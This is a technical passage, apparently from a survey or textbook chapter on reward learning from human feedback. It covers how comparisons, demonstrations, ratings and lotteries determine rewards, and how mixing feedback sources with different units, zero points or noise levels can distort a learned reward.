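| Error-free choices between lotteries | Rescaling, and potential shaping with equal potentials at every start | Interval scale for returns |

The row for noisy demonstrations holds because shaping lowers the long-run values of all the actions in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), and a noisy demonstrator's choices depend only on the differences between those values. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) notes that demonstrations can therefore rank the actions within a state exactly but leave comparisons between states ambiguous. Economists who study sequences of choices reached a very similar result earlier, which *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces to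 Magnac and Thesmar (2002). *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to much more general sets of states and actions.

When a language model answers a single prompt, the only state with a free potential is the prompt. Potential shaping then only subtracts the same number from the rewards of all answers to that prompt, which moves the arbitrary zero of an ordinary difference scale. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that fixing the reward of one reference answer makes the reward unique. The rows for complete trajectories assume that people also compare trajectories with different starts. This assumption fails when annotators only compare answers to the same prompt.

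The catalogue does not include ratings. If β is known and the cut-points are fixed, ratings of complete trajectories determine returns on a difference scale, just as ratings of single answers do for rewards.

### Why noisy comparisons determine more

As with single answers, the mistakes in noisy comparisons of trajectories reveal distances in reward that error-free comparisons may not. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on seeing each pair many times.

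Comparisons of fragments can also determine the zero. Suppose an annotator compares a clip of the robot picking up a cup, which has reward r, with an empty clip, whose return is 0 by definition. The annotator chooses the cup clip with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βr)), which determines r if β is known. This is the only row of the table in which the feedback determines every step reward completely, but it is the least realistic, because annotators rarely compare a step with an empty clip.

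Error-free comparisons can sometimes reveal the ratios between rewards too. Suppose wiping the table earns 1 and mopping the floor earns 1.9. With a discount factor of 0.9, wiping the table twice returns 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, so an error-free annotator is indifferent between wiping twice and mopping once. That tie holds only if the rewards are in the ratio 1 to 1.9. Similarly, a pan balance shows only which side is heavier, but it can establish that one object weighs as much as two others together. Other tasks do not allow such combinations. If the robot can take one rewarding step and earns nothing afterwards, every positive reward for that step gives the same order.

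Lotteries replace the annotator's noise with stated probabilities. A person might be offered a choice between answer C for certain and a gamble that gives D with probability p and A otherwise. Someone who goes by the average reward prefers the gamble when 5p is greater than 2, or when p is above 0.4. This switching point puts C 40% of the way from A to D, even if the annotator never makes a mistake. The mathematics goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of utility in the 1940s. It assumes that people choose by average reward, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that people are often sensitive to risk.

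### When β is unknown

The results for noisy feedback assume that β is known. If it isn't, the data don't determine the unit of reward either, so the difference scales in the table become interval scales and the absolute scale for noisy comparisons of fragments becomes a ratio scale. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a pair that simulated annotators label correctly 90% of the time, or 75% of the time if either the noise doubles or the difference in return halves.

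Some uses of a reward only require it to rank all policies correctly, where a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Skalse and Abate prove that a developer who assumes the wrong β for a noisy demonstrator will still learn such a reward. They also prove that any other error in this response model can make the ranking wrong. The guarantee for a wrong β requires the demonstrator to have the same β in every state, so it doesn't cover an owner who is careful in the kitchen and careless in the hall.

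The requirements are much looser if the developer only wants to find the best policy. The demonstrator then just has to choose the best actions more often than any others in each state, whatever the exact probabilities.

### Uses that need only order, and uses that need distances

Best-of-n selection keeps the best of n drafts. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that it requires only a correct ranking, so an ordinal scale is enough. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) trains a language model to imitate the results of this selection, and its training objective also depends only on how the rewards rank. Error-free comparisons between drafts for the same prompt are therefore sufficient for both methods. A developer deciding whether a hundred drafts are worth the computation would also need the distances between rewards, because a ranking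 doesn't show how much the extra drafts are likely to improve the result.

When outcomes depend on chance, choosing the better option can require the distances between rewards as well as their order, as with the model that gives B or D. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem for an agent's actions. A safe action always earns 0, and a risky one either loses 10 or wins some amount, with equal chances. Error-free comparisons of the outcomes are the same whether the win is 9 or 11, but the risky action is better on average only if the win is 11.

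Skalse and Abate show that two rewards rank all policies by expected return in the same way if and only if they differ only by a combination of potential shaping, positive rescaling and moving reward between the chance outcomes of an action. For answers to a single prompt, this allows only transformations of the reward x to ax + b with a > 0, so averaging over chance requires an interval scale. Noisy demonstrations, noisy comparisons, exact returns and choices between lotteries all meet this requirement.

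Perfect demonstrations don't determine the ranking of all policies, except in the trivial case of one state and two actions. They do determine the best policy by definition, which is enough for a developer who needs only that policy. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of feedback are sufficient for finding the best policy in a fixed environment, with error-free comparisons an exception. But they also observe that practical training often stops short of the best policy. Suppose a small language model can't write D. Perfect demonstrations of D are as consistent with rewards of 4, 3, 0 and 5 for A, B, C and D as with the true rewards. A developer who learned the incorrect rewards would train the small model to write A, the worst answer.

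### Training with a penalty needs a consistent unit

In training with a divergence penalty of weight τ, let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and p(y) the probability that the trained model gives it. The objective is

Σ p(y) [r(y) − τ ln(p(y) / p₀(y))].

Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns this into

−τ Σ p(y) ln(p(y) / (p₀(y) exp(r(y)/τ))).

Apart from a constant, the sum is the divergence between the trained model and a distribution proportional to p₀(y) exp(r(y)/τ). The objective is therefore highest when the two are equal, as *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (2025) derives:

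p(y) ∝ p₀(y) exp(r(y)/τ).

Adding a constant to the rewards of all the answers to a prompt multiplies every term by the same factor, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the zero can be chosen separately for each prompt. The unit does matter, because the reward is divided by τ. Suppose the starting model gives A, B, C and D with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 25% and 5%, and τ is 1.

| Answer | Starting model | Trained on half the true rewards | Trained on the true rewards | Trained on twice the true rewards |
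|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 18.3% | 3.8% | 0.04% |
| B | 30% | 22.7% | 7.8% | 0.2% |
| C | 25% | 31.1% | 17.6% | 1.2% |
| D | 5% | 27.9% | 70.8% | 98.5% |

When the rewards are half their true size, the trained model's most common answer is C instead of D. A developer who knew that every reward had been halved could fix this by halving τ. So this use needs an interval scale with the same unit for every prompt, and a τ chosen to suit that unit.

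Comparisons don't guarantee a common unit if some annotators are noisier than others. If the developer assumes β = 1 throughout, a prompt judged by annotators with β = 0.5 gets half the true rewards, and one judged by annotators with β = 2 gets twice the true rewards. No single τ can correct both, so the model will stay close to its original behaviour on the first prompt and depart almost entirely from it on the second, only because different people labelled them.

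The distances between rewards also affect how quickly the model being trained learns. Razin and colleagues define the reward variance as the spread of the rewards across the answers this model is currently likely to give. They prove that, other things equal, the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this lower bound is ten times longer. A reward model that ranks every answer correctly can therefore train a model arbitrarily slowly if it gives nearly equal rewards to the likely answers. They also construct cases in which a reward model that gets almost every ranking wrong raises the true reward faster than one that gets every ranking right.

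Multiplying all the rewards by a constant also changes the variance, so Razin and colleagues normalise the rewards in their experiments to make the variance reflect how well a reward separates answers. In these experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on an imperfect reward with a higher variance sometimes raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. A correct interval scale therefore does not guarantee fast training.

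### Episodes of variable length need a zero

Adding the same amount to every step's reward can change which behaviour is best if the system's behaviour affects how long an episode (one run of the task) lasts. Suppose a robot receives 1 for reaching a goal and −0.1 for each step, without discounting. Reaching the goal in 5 steps gives a total of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while wandering for 20 steps without reaching it gives −2. Adding 0.2 to every step changes the step reward from −0.1 to 0.1. Reaching the goal then gives 1.5 and wandering gives 2, so the robot should avoid the goal.

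The same change is harmless if the task never ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, giving every state a potential of −2 adds 0.9 × (−2) + 2 = 0.2 to the reward at every step, which raises the return of every trajectory by 2. This doesn't work in a task that can end, because the potential of the final state must be 0. A reward's zero point can therefore be arbitrary in a task that never ends but need to be fixed in one that can.

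Comparisons reveal the error only if the clips differ in length. Knox and colleagues point out that developers typically show annotators pairs of clips with the same number of steps. The extra 0.2 per step then adds the same amount to both returns and leaves every choice probability unchanged. If annotators instead compared the 5-step trajectory with the 20-step one, the shorter trajectory's return would be 2.5 higher under the true reward but 0.5 lower under the altered one, so their choices would soon reveal the error. This assumes that annotators respond to the total and not, for instance, to how well the robot does per step.

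In small grid worlds where episodes could end early, rewards that Knox and colleagues learned from equal-length clips performed "catastrophically poorly" without a correction, whether the labels were human or simulated. They suggest that the common practice of giving every episode a fixed length may partly be a way to avoid this problem. Another remedy, which the 2023 paper on optimal advantage uses, is to treat a finished episode as continuing with steps that earn exactly 0. The constant then doesn't apply to some steps in a clip where the robot finishes early, so comparing that clip with one where the robot keeps moving provides evidence about where the reward's zero lies.

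The same difficulty arises in learning from demonstrations. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) studied methods that train a classifier to tell an expert's steps from the system's own and compute the reward from its output. One common reward formula is never negative. In the paper's example, the expert moves from a first state to a second and then to the goal. The formula gives these steps about 0.30 and 0.48, and almost 0 for going back from the second state to the first. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 0.77, but going back once before finishing has a return of 1.06. Another common formula is never positive, which encourages the system to end the episode as soon as possible.

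Such a bias can easily be mistaken for success, because a method biased toward finishing early will look good on any task where finishing early is right. *DERAIL* (2020) therefore includes a pair of test tasks that differ only in whether each step earns +1 or −1, so a method biased in either direction fails one of them. Kostrikov and colleagues removed the bias by learning a reward for the state after the end of the episode, instead of assuming that this reward is 0.

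The same problem could arise with language models that hold conversations. Developers usually train current systems on each reply separately, which Knox and colleagues note amounts to a discount factor of 0. If they instead added up the scores of all replies in a conversation, the reward model's arbitrary zero point would encourage the system to prolong conversations or cut them short.

### Using the reward under new conditions

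All these requirements are for a system that will use the reward in the environment where the developer learned it. Skalse and Abate prove that the guarantees no longer hold if the discount factor or the effects of actions change.

In the version of the tray rewards with a tray potential of −2, fetching the tray earns −1.8 and clearing the table earns 5. This version leads to the same choices as the true reward when the discount factor is 0.9, but not when it is 0.5. Fetching the tray then returns −1.8 + 0.5 × 5 = 0.7, which is less than the 1 for picking up a cup. Under the true reward, fetching the tray would return 1.5 and still be the better choice.

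A change in the environment can do similar damage. Suppose the robot slips on half of its trips to fetch the tray, and the true reward for the trip is 0 whether it slips or not. A reward of −10 for slipping and 10 for staying upright also averages 0, so noisy demonstrations can't rule it out. In a home where the robot slips only 10% of the time, that reward averages 8 per trip, and the robot would have a strong reason to keep fetching trays.

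These are worst cases, and a sensible learning method might never choose such a strange reward. Skalse and colleagues add that the second problem disappears if the reward can depend only on the state and the action, not on what happens next. Comparisons of trajectories also avoid it, because annotators see whether the robot slipped and judge each outcome separately.

### What combining two kinds of feedback guarantees

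If two kinds of feedback leave different changes to the reward undetected, using both should narrow the reward further than using either alone. Skalse and colleagues prove this for any two incomparable sources, meaning that each can separate some pair of rewards that the other can't. A reward that fits both datasets must fit the first, so the combination is at least as informative as the first source alone. It is strictly more informative because the second source separates a pair that the first can't. The same argument works with the sources swapped.

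For example, suppose a robot can continue in one of three ways, with true expected returns of −2, 1 and 3. Error-free comparisons establish only the order of the three, so they also fit returns of 1, 2 and 3. An owner who presses stop whenever the expected return from continuing is negative reveals only which returns are below 0, so these presses also fit −1, 3 and 1. Together, the two kinds of feedback establish the order and where zero falls, which rules out both wrong sets, but they don't establish any of the distances between returns. The theorem guarantees that combining incomparable sources removes some ambiguity, but the remaining ambiguity may still make the reward unsuitable for a particular use.

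The theorem also assumes that both kinds of feedback come from the same underlying reward, that the developer has the right response model for each, and that the data are unlimited. Even then, in many pairs of sources, one source already determines everything the other does. For example, in a fixed environment with known β, noisy comparisons of complete trajectories reveal every change in the reward that noisy demonstrations reveal, and some that they don't, so adding unlimited demonstrations would teach the developer nothing new. If neither β is known, combining the two sources still doesn't determine the reward's unit.

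With limited data, combining different kinds of feedback can help simply because they cover different situations. In a simulated grid world, *MAVRL* (2026) found that demonstrations gave confident estimates along the expert's path but left large areas uncertain. Comparisons covered more of the grid but sometimes gave high rewards to places that the agent merely passed through often. Ratings identified the goal, and stop signals identified the places to avoid. A reward model trained on all four closely matched the true reward.

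The guarantee applies to a single reward that fits both datasets, not to the average of two rewards that each fit one. In the example of the three ways to continue, the returns (1, 2, 3) and (−1, 3, 1) average to (0, 2.5, 2). This ranks the second option above the third, which contradicts the comparisons, and gives the first option a return of 0, which contradicts the owner's decision to press stop.

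## Adding losses, averaging models and training in stages

Developers who collect several kinds of feedback usually combine them by summing a loss for each kind, by averaging separately trained reward models, or by training one model on each kind in turn. Any of these methods can produce a reward that ranks options wrongly, even if each source of feedback was right about everything it covered.

Suppose the robot's owner cares equally about cups and plates, so that the true reward is x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is the number of cups the robot puts away and x₂ the number of plates. The owner first compares clips that differ only in the number of cups. The owner's inverse temperature β is 1 for these comparisons, so they pick the clip with one more cup 73.1% of the time. The owner also demonstrates what to do with a single plate. People can be more careful when acting than when judging clips, so suppose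 β is 3 for the demonstrations. The owner then puts the plate away 95.3% of the time.

A developer who assumes β = 1 for both takes the logarithm of the odds in each case and gets 1 for a cup and 3 for a plate. The learned reward is therefore x₁ + 3x₂. It assigns 3 to one plate (0, 1) and 2 to two cups (2, 0), although their true rewards are 1 and 2, respectively.

Both sources were correct, but they used different units. The comparisons measured cups in units of the owner's noise when judging, and the demonstrations measured plates in units of the owner's noise when acting, which is a third as large as the noise when judging. Collecting more data of both kinds wouldn't correct the error, and testing on held-out data wouldn't reveal it, since the learned reward predicts both percentages exactly. The error would appear only if someone had to choose between cups and plates.

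Multiplying one of the losses by a weight doesn't help either. The demonstration loss depends only on the reward for a plate, and it is lowest when that reward is 3, whether the loss counts once or ten times. A weight matters only where the sources overlap. If the owner also compared clips that differ by one plate, the clip with the plate would win 73.1% of the time. A model trained on equal numbers of these comparisons and of demonstrations would fit the average rate, 84.2%, and give a plate a reward of 1.67. Two cups would then correctly rank above one plate. The developer could also notice the problem, because the fitted rate would match neither source.

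### Adding a rating loss to a comparison loss

To train on comparisons and ratings together, a developer can minimise

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) + λ × (r − rating)²,

where σ is the logistic function and λ is the weight of the rating loss. In the comparison term, a reward difference of 1 means one unit of noise. In the rating term, it means one point on the form.

Suppose two answers have average ratings of 6 and 7 on a scale from 1 to 10. A model that fits these ratings gives the answers a reward gap of 1, which implies that people would choose the higher-rated answer 73% of the time. If the developer first rescales the ratings to run from 0 to 1, the gap shrinks to 1/9 and the implied preference falls to 53%, even though the raters' opinions haven't changed.

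Now suppose that people comparing the two answers choose the better one 73% of the time. The table shows the gap that minimises the combined loss, which averages the comparison term over many comparisons and sums the squared errors of the two answers.

| λ | Gap with ratings from 1 to 10 | Gap with ratings from 0 to 1 | Preference implied by the gap in the third column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.96 | 72% |
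| 0.1 | 1 | 0.71 | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 57% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.13 | 53% |

With the original numbers, both terms are lowest at a gap of 1, so λ makes no difference. With the rescaled numbers, every λ gives a gap between 0.11 and 1. A very small λ brings this pair close to the right gap, but answers that have only ratings still end up 0.11 apart for each point of difference on the form. Under a fixed divergence penalty, training would then change the system's behaviour much less on rated prompts than on compared ones.

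The developer can repair this by multiplying the reward difference inside the comparison term by 9, which amounts to setting β to 9. Also multiplying λ by 81 restores the original balance exactly, because the squared errors have shrunk by a factor of 9². Changing λ alone isn't enough, because λ multiplies the loss and doesn't rescale the reward difference inside the comparison term.

λ does have a proper use. Minimising squared error with weight λ is equivalent to assuming that ratings vary normally around the reward with a variance of 1/(2λ), so noisier ratings call for a smaller λ. Weights can also reflect how much data each source supplies. Brown and colleagues first normalise the loss from each source, so that the size of a training batch doesn't matter, and then weight the sources by the amount of data in the whole dataset. With 1,000 comparisons and one demonstration, they reason, a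 developer would probably care more about fitting the comparisons.

Shifting every rating by the same amount is harmless because it doesn't change the differences between rewards. For example, recoding a scale of 1 to 10 as 0 to 9 lowers every reward by 1. But if the steps on the rating form represent unequal differences in quality, no choice of weight or unit can correct for that.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, avoid the conflict between units by giving the model two final layers on top of a shared network. One computes a score for the comparison loss, and the other predicts ratings for attributes such as helpfulness and correctness. If a developer rescales the ratings, the weights in the rating layer can shrink to match without changing the comparison score. The rating loss still becomes 81 times smaller, which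 reduces its influence on the shared network, but here multiplying λ by 81 is enough to undo the change.

Training both outputs together gave better scores than training either alone. With Mistral 7B as the base model and 40,000 comparisons, the average of the predicted ratings scored 79.9% on RewardBench, against 66.0% for a model trained only on ratings. With the smaller Gemma 2B, the comparison output scored 71.0%, against 64.2% for a model trained only on comparisons. The joint models were trained on more data than the single-output models, so the results show that the extra feedback helped, but not that mixing two kinds of feedback is better than using the same amount of one kind.

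Separate outputs leave the developer with several numbers in different units. Zhang and colleagues tried both the comparison output alone and its average with the predicted ratings. The two performed about equally well when used to train a language model or select among its answers.

### Averaging separately trained models

Unlike adding losses, averaging models lets each model fit its own data in its own unit, but the average still mixes those units. Wang and colleagues report that their rating model's scores typically stay between 0 and 4, the range of the rating form, while their best comparison model's scores ran from −33.5 to 2.7 on the answers in RewardBench. Part of that wide range probably reflects differences between prompts, which are meaningless in a model trained on comparisons within prompts. Even so, the comparison model would probably determine the result in most cases if the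 two models were simply averaged.

Zhang and colleagues averaged a separately trained comparison model and rating model. The average did worse than the comparison model alone in best-of-n selection on prompts unlike those in the training data. They attribute this to the weakness of the rating model. A mismatch of units could also have contributed, since a weak model harms an average more if its outputs are widely spread.

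Developers usually standardise each model's outputs before averaging, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation over some sample of answers. This cancels any change of unit or zero point. If two models measure the same reward on interval scales and the developer standardises both on the same answers, their outputs will agree apart from errors, which averaging will reduce.

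But standardising makes the unit depend on the sample. The rewards for the four answers A, B, C and D are 0, 1, 2 and 5, with a standard deviation of 1.87, so the gap between B and C becomes 0.53. Without D, the standard deviation is 0.82, and the same gap becomes 1.22. If a developer standardises one model on all four answers and another on only A, B and C, the difference between B and C will count 2.3 times as much in the second model, even if both models gave identical rewards before standardising.

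A more serious problem arises if one model has learned only about cups and another only about plates. Standardising removes the error caused by the different values of β, because it no longer matters whether a plate's reward was 1 or 3. But the less a feature varies in the sample, the more each unit of it now counts, regardless of what the owner wants. If the clips in the sample contain 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 cups equally often, the standard deviation is 1.41 cups, and each cup is worth 0.71. If half of the clips contain one plate and the rest none, the standard deviation is 0.5 plates, and a plate is worth 2. One plate again beats two cups, by 2 to 1.41. If only a tenth of the clips contain a plate, a plate is worth 3.33.

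Metz and colleagues tested averaging in their 2025 experiments, which covered ten simulated environments. They trained a separate reward model on each of six kinds of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, scores for groups of similar situations, and comparisons between such groups. In HalfCheetah, where a two-legged figure learns to run, agents trained on the average of all six rewards matched those trained on the best single kind of feedback and clearly beat those trained on the typical kind. In Walker2d, agents trained on the average did no better than those trained on the typical kind, and sometimes did worse.

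Metz and colleagues also tried giving more weight to reward models that were more certain, measuring certainty by how closely several slightly different versions of a model agreed. If the weight is one over the standard deviation of these versions' outputs, halving a model's outputs doubles its weight, so its contribution relative to the others stays the same. Each model's output is then measured in units of its own uncertainty instead of its original unit. They caution that the uncertainty estimates may have been poorly calibrated.

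In an earlier trial in HalfCheetah, Metz and colleagues found that every pair of feedback types without corrections did better than either type alone, but including corrections, the weakest type, reduced the benefit. They standardised the outputs because they were "not on the same scale", and updated the mean and standard deviation during training. Both change as the agent improves, so the same movement can earn different rewards early and late in training.

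The simulated feedback suited averaging unusually well. Metz and colleagues produced ratings by dividing the range of true returns into ten bins of equal width, so the step from 3 to 4 was worth as much as the step from 8 to 9, as the squared-error loss assumes. Human raters may not space their categories so evenly. All the feedback also came from the same true reward, or from expert agents trained on it, and covered similar behaviour. In their baseline tests the comparisons contained no errors, so the unit of the comparison model depended on things such as when training stopped. The mixed results under these conditions are a reason for caution when the feedback comes from real people.

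One untested explanation for the difference between the two environments is that a Walker2d run ends when the figure falls, while every HalfCheetah run has the same length. An arbitrary zero point in the averaged reward could therefore change how strongly the reward favors staying upright in Walker2d, but would make no difference in HalfCheetah.

### Training in stages

The oldest of these methods in deep reinforcement learning uses the kinds of feedback one after another. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) first trained an agent to imitate an expert's play in nine video games. They then trained a reward model on comparisons of clips less than two seconds long and used it to improve the agent. In the basic version, they trained the reward model only on comparisons, without using the demonstrations.

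The agent's training still depended on the scale of the learned reward. Part of its training loss required the expert's actions to have a higher estimated value than other actions by a fixed margin. These values are in the same unit as the learned reward, so doubling the reward would halve the relative size of the margin. Ibarz and colleagues note that the scale of a reward learned from comparisons is arbitrary, and that reinforcement learning is very sensitive to it. Every 100,000 steps, they standardised the reward to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05 over the clips that annotators had compared so far. They chose 0.05 by experiment. Shifting the mean was safe because they hid the end of each game from the agent, which turned play into one continuous episode.

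Another version also used the demonstrations to train the reward model. The researchers paired expert clips with clips of the agent's early play and automatically labelled the expert clip as better. These labels helped in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, three games that require a lot of exploration. They hurt performance in Breakout because the expert had missed the best strategy, tunnelling behind the wall of bricks.

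The main method of combining imitation with comparisons beat imitation alone in every game except Private Eye, where adding comparisons badly hurt performance unless the reward model also used the automatic labels. Adding demonstrations to comparisons greatly improved performance in four games but reduced it in Enduro, where the expert played rather badly. Most of the comparisons came from a program that knew the game's score, so these results mainly concern feedback that follows a single known reward.

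Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter language model in stages, first on ratings of helpfulness and then on comparisons of the same answers. The table gives the overall accuracy on RewardBench for each of the three comparison losses they tried.

| Comparison loss | Starting from a general language model | Starting from the rating model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| With a margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
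| Weighted by strength of preference | 92.7% | 93.7% |

The rating model alone scored 93.0%, so only the weighted loss improved on it. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, so a score near 93% has a sampling error of about half a point, and the best model gained 1 point from staging. Staging raised the score with all three losses, which is better evidence that it helps than any one of the differences. Wang and colleagues think staging helped because ratings and comparisons contain complementary information. They also expected the rating model to be a better starting point than a general language model, which has a high loss when training on comparisons begins.

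The final model didn't keep the rating scale. Its scores could fall to −33.5, and Wang and colleagues stress that they are meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt. They recommend using a rating model to filter training data by a fixed threshold, such as keeping only answers that score above 3. Adding the comparison stage therefore makes the model less suitable for this kind of filtering.

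The scale disappears because the comparison stage minimises only the comparison loss. If the comparisons determine a gap between rewards, enough training will lead to that gap from any starting point. The starting point has a lasting effect only on what the comparisons do not determine. In the example with cups and plates, a developer who trained on demonstrations first would start the comparison stage with a reward of 3 for a plate. Comparisons of cups would then set the reward for a cup to 1 and leave the plate at 3. Training in stages therefore produces the same error as adding the losses.

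If the developer also penalises large weights, the reward for a plate will shrink towards 0 during the comparison stage, because nothing in the new data supports it. Brown and colleagues warn of this kind of forgetting. They compared staged training with LEOPARD, their method for training on demonstrations and comparisons together. In HalfCheetah, LEOPARD reached an average true return of 5,650, compared with 1,540 for the best staged version. In Ant, where a four-legged figure learns to walk, the returns were 2,630 and −766.

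The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of staging, because LEOPARD was also given the ranking of the demonstrations and used a different loss for them. There are signs of forgetting, though. In Ant, the method used for the first stage reached 1,780 when trained only on demonstrations, but training on half as many demonstrations and then on comparisons ended below zero.

Brown and colleagues also varied the mixture of feedback, reducing the amount of each kind to keep the total roughly constant. No mixture was best in every task. Combining demonstrations and comparisons worked best in HalfCheetah, though its lead was about as large as the uncertainty in the results. Using only demonstrations of good behaviour worked best in Ant and in a spacecraft-landing task.

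### Why merging often works anyway

Merged reward models usually do better than one would expect from the example with cups and plates. One reason is that good qualities tend to go together. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are normally distributed across answers with equal spread. If they are independent, the wrong reward x₁ + 3x₂ still puts 85% of random pairs in the right order. If their correlation is 0.8, the figure rises to 95%. The wrong weight does much damage to the ranking only when answers that are better on one quality tend to be worse on the other. With a correlation of −0.8, the figure falls to 69%.

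Training tends to expose this competition. Suppose the robot can put away two cups in the time it takes to put away one plate. A robot trained on x₁ + 3x₂ will spend all its time on plates and earn half the true reward it could have earned from cups. A developer who tested this reward on random clips might have seen few errors, because cups and plates rarely competed in them.

Zhang and colleagues use a similar correlation to explain why training with two outputs works. They assume that the features which distinguish preferred answers are, on the whole, positively related to the ratings. From this they prove that an answer's average predicted rating is at least c times its comparison score, minus ε, where c and ε are constants. If c is positive, a higher comparison score raises this lower bound. But the theorem's assumptions bound both outputs, so an inequality of this form always holds for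 a large enough ε. The bound is useful for a particular answer only if ε is small.

Another reason is that the sources overlap. In the data that Wang and colleagues used, the same pool of annotators rated and compared the same answers, and the strength of a preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. Sources that agree this closely rarely push a reward model's scores in opposite directions. Where they use different units, the overlap limits the resulting errors, as it did when the owner compared plates as well as cups.

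The usual tests can also miss errors of scale. RewardBench checks only whether a model ranks two answers to the same prompt correctly, so a model can score well with the wrong unit, a different unit for each prompt or no meaningful zero. A high score after merging is good evidence that the model orders answers correctly, but little evidence that the distances between their rewards are right.

### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

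Many recent reward models avoid the problem by using only one kind of feedback. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the model trained on comparisons as the standard one. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) also calls the comparison loss the default for this kind of data, and lists avoiding unreliable absolute scores as an advantage. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, warns that the result is "not an absolute measurement device". The conventional reward models in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) use comparisons weighted by strength of preference.

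Leaving out ratings may reduce a reward model's performance. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compared rating models with comparison models across many base models, using the same HelpSteer2 answers as Wang and colleagues. The rating models did much better, whereas Wang and colleagues had found the two about equal at 70 billion parameters. The rating and comparison datasets don't match perfectly, because the comparisons leave out pairs of answers that annotators couldn't choose between.

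Other developers use generative reward models, which are language models that write a critique before judging an answer. *RRC* (2026) reports an experiment in which a generative model and an ordinary reward model learned from the same comparisons. The generative model was much better at ranking answers, but most of its advantage disappeared when its scores served as rewards in reinforcement learning. The paper therefore proposes building the reward from rankings.

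A ranking has no distances, so someone has to supply them. One of the methods that *RankBuffer* (2026) uses for comparison ranks the n answers to a prompt and gives the answer in place s a reward of

2(n − s)/(n − 1) − 1.

For D, C, B and A, the rewards are 1, 0.33, −0.33 and −1. D's lead over C is the same as C's lead over B, although the true leads are 3 and 1. Adding a fifth answer would reduce the gap between neighbours from 0.67 to 0.5. Other methods in the same study ask a model for a score from 1 to 10 and convert it so that each point is worth 0.2.

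In both cases, the developers add a separate reward for following the required format. How much quality the system should give up for correct formatting therefore depends on the conversion and, with rankings, also on the number of answers in the group. Some training methods, such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then standardise the total reward within each group of answers. This removes the total's unit but doesn't change the relative weight of quality and format, which the developers set when they added the two rewards.

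## One shared reward with a separate response model for each feedback type

The developer who learned x₁ + 3x₂ for cups and plates went wrong by assuming that the owner is as careful when judging clips as when acting. One remedy is to keep a single reward but give each kind of feedback its own response model. If β is 1 for the comparisons and 3 for the demonstrations, the same percentages imply a reward of 1 for a cup and 3/3 = 1 for a plate, which is correct. This works only if the developer knows both values of β, or at least their ratio.

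### Every response as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a common form for such response models. They treat every response as a choice from a set of options, each of which stands for some behaviour. If r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that option c stands for, then

P(c) = exp(βr(c)) / Σ exp(βr(c′)),

where the sum runs over all the options.

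In a comparison, the options are the two items, each standing for itself, so the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model. In a demonstration, the options are all the behaviours the person could have shown, which gives the usual model of a noisy demonstrator. Other responses are less direct. When an owner can press a stop button, not pressing it stands for whatever the robot was about to do, and pressing it stands for staying still until the end of the run. The instruction "avoid the rug" stands for an equal mixture of all the routes that miss the rug.

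As β grows, the best option's probability approaches 1, and each response turns into a set of inequalities. Larian and colleagues use this limit in their proofs about error-free feedback.

Ratings fit less neatly because their labels don't stand for different behaviours. An answer stays the same whether a rater gives it a 3 or a 4. The closest case that Jeon and colleagues cover is reward and punishment, where a person responds to a robot's behaviour with +1 or −1. They let +1 stand for what the robot did and −1 for what the person expected it to do, citing evidence that people judge robots against their expectations. This works like a thumbs-up button whose cut-point is the reward of the expected behaviour.

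The ordered logit extends the same idea to five categories. A rater with four cut-points acts as if comparing the answer with four imaginary answers, one at each cut-point, and gives a rating one higher than the number it beats. But all four comparisons come from a single impression, so a developer can't count one rating as four independent ones.

Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form by imagining a person who settles for "good enough". Suppose we know only how far the person's choices fall short of the best option on average. The exponential formula gives the most random choices consistent with that shortfall, so it assumes nothing more about the person. Each shortfall corresponds to one value of β. With the four answers A, B, C and D, whose rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 5, a demonstrator with β = 1 falls short by 0.24 on average and one with β = 2 by 0.009.

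### β as a unit and a weight

If the responses are independent once the reward is fixed, the probability of a whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the individual responses:

P(all responses) = P₁(c₁) × P₂(c₂) × P₃(c₃) × …

Each factor uses the β and the set of options for its kind of feedback. The developer chooses the reward that maximizes the product. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, this still means adding losses, but now every loss is computed from the same reward in the same unit. Each source's β scales that unit relative to the source's noise.

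β also determines how much each source counts. Suppose two sources measure the same gap Δ between two options. Near the best fit, each response counts in proportion to its Fisher information, a standard measure of how much one observation narrows an estimate, which here equals β²P(1 − P). The table compares a clip comparison with β = 1 and a demonstrated choice between two actions with β = 3.

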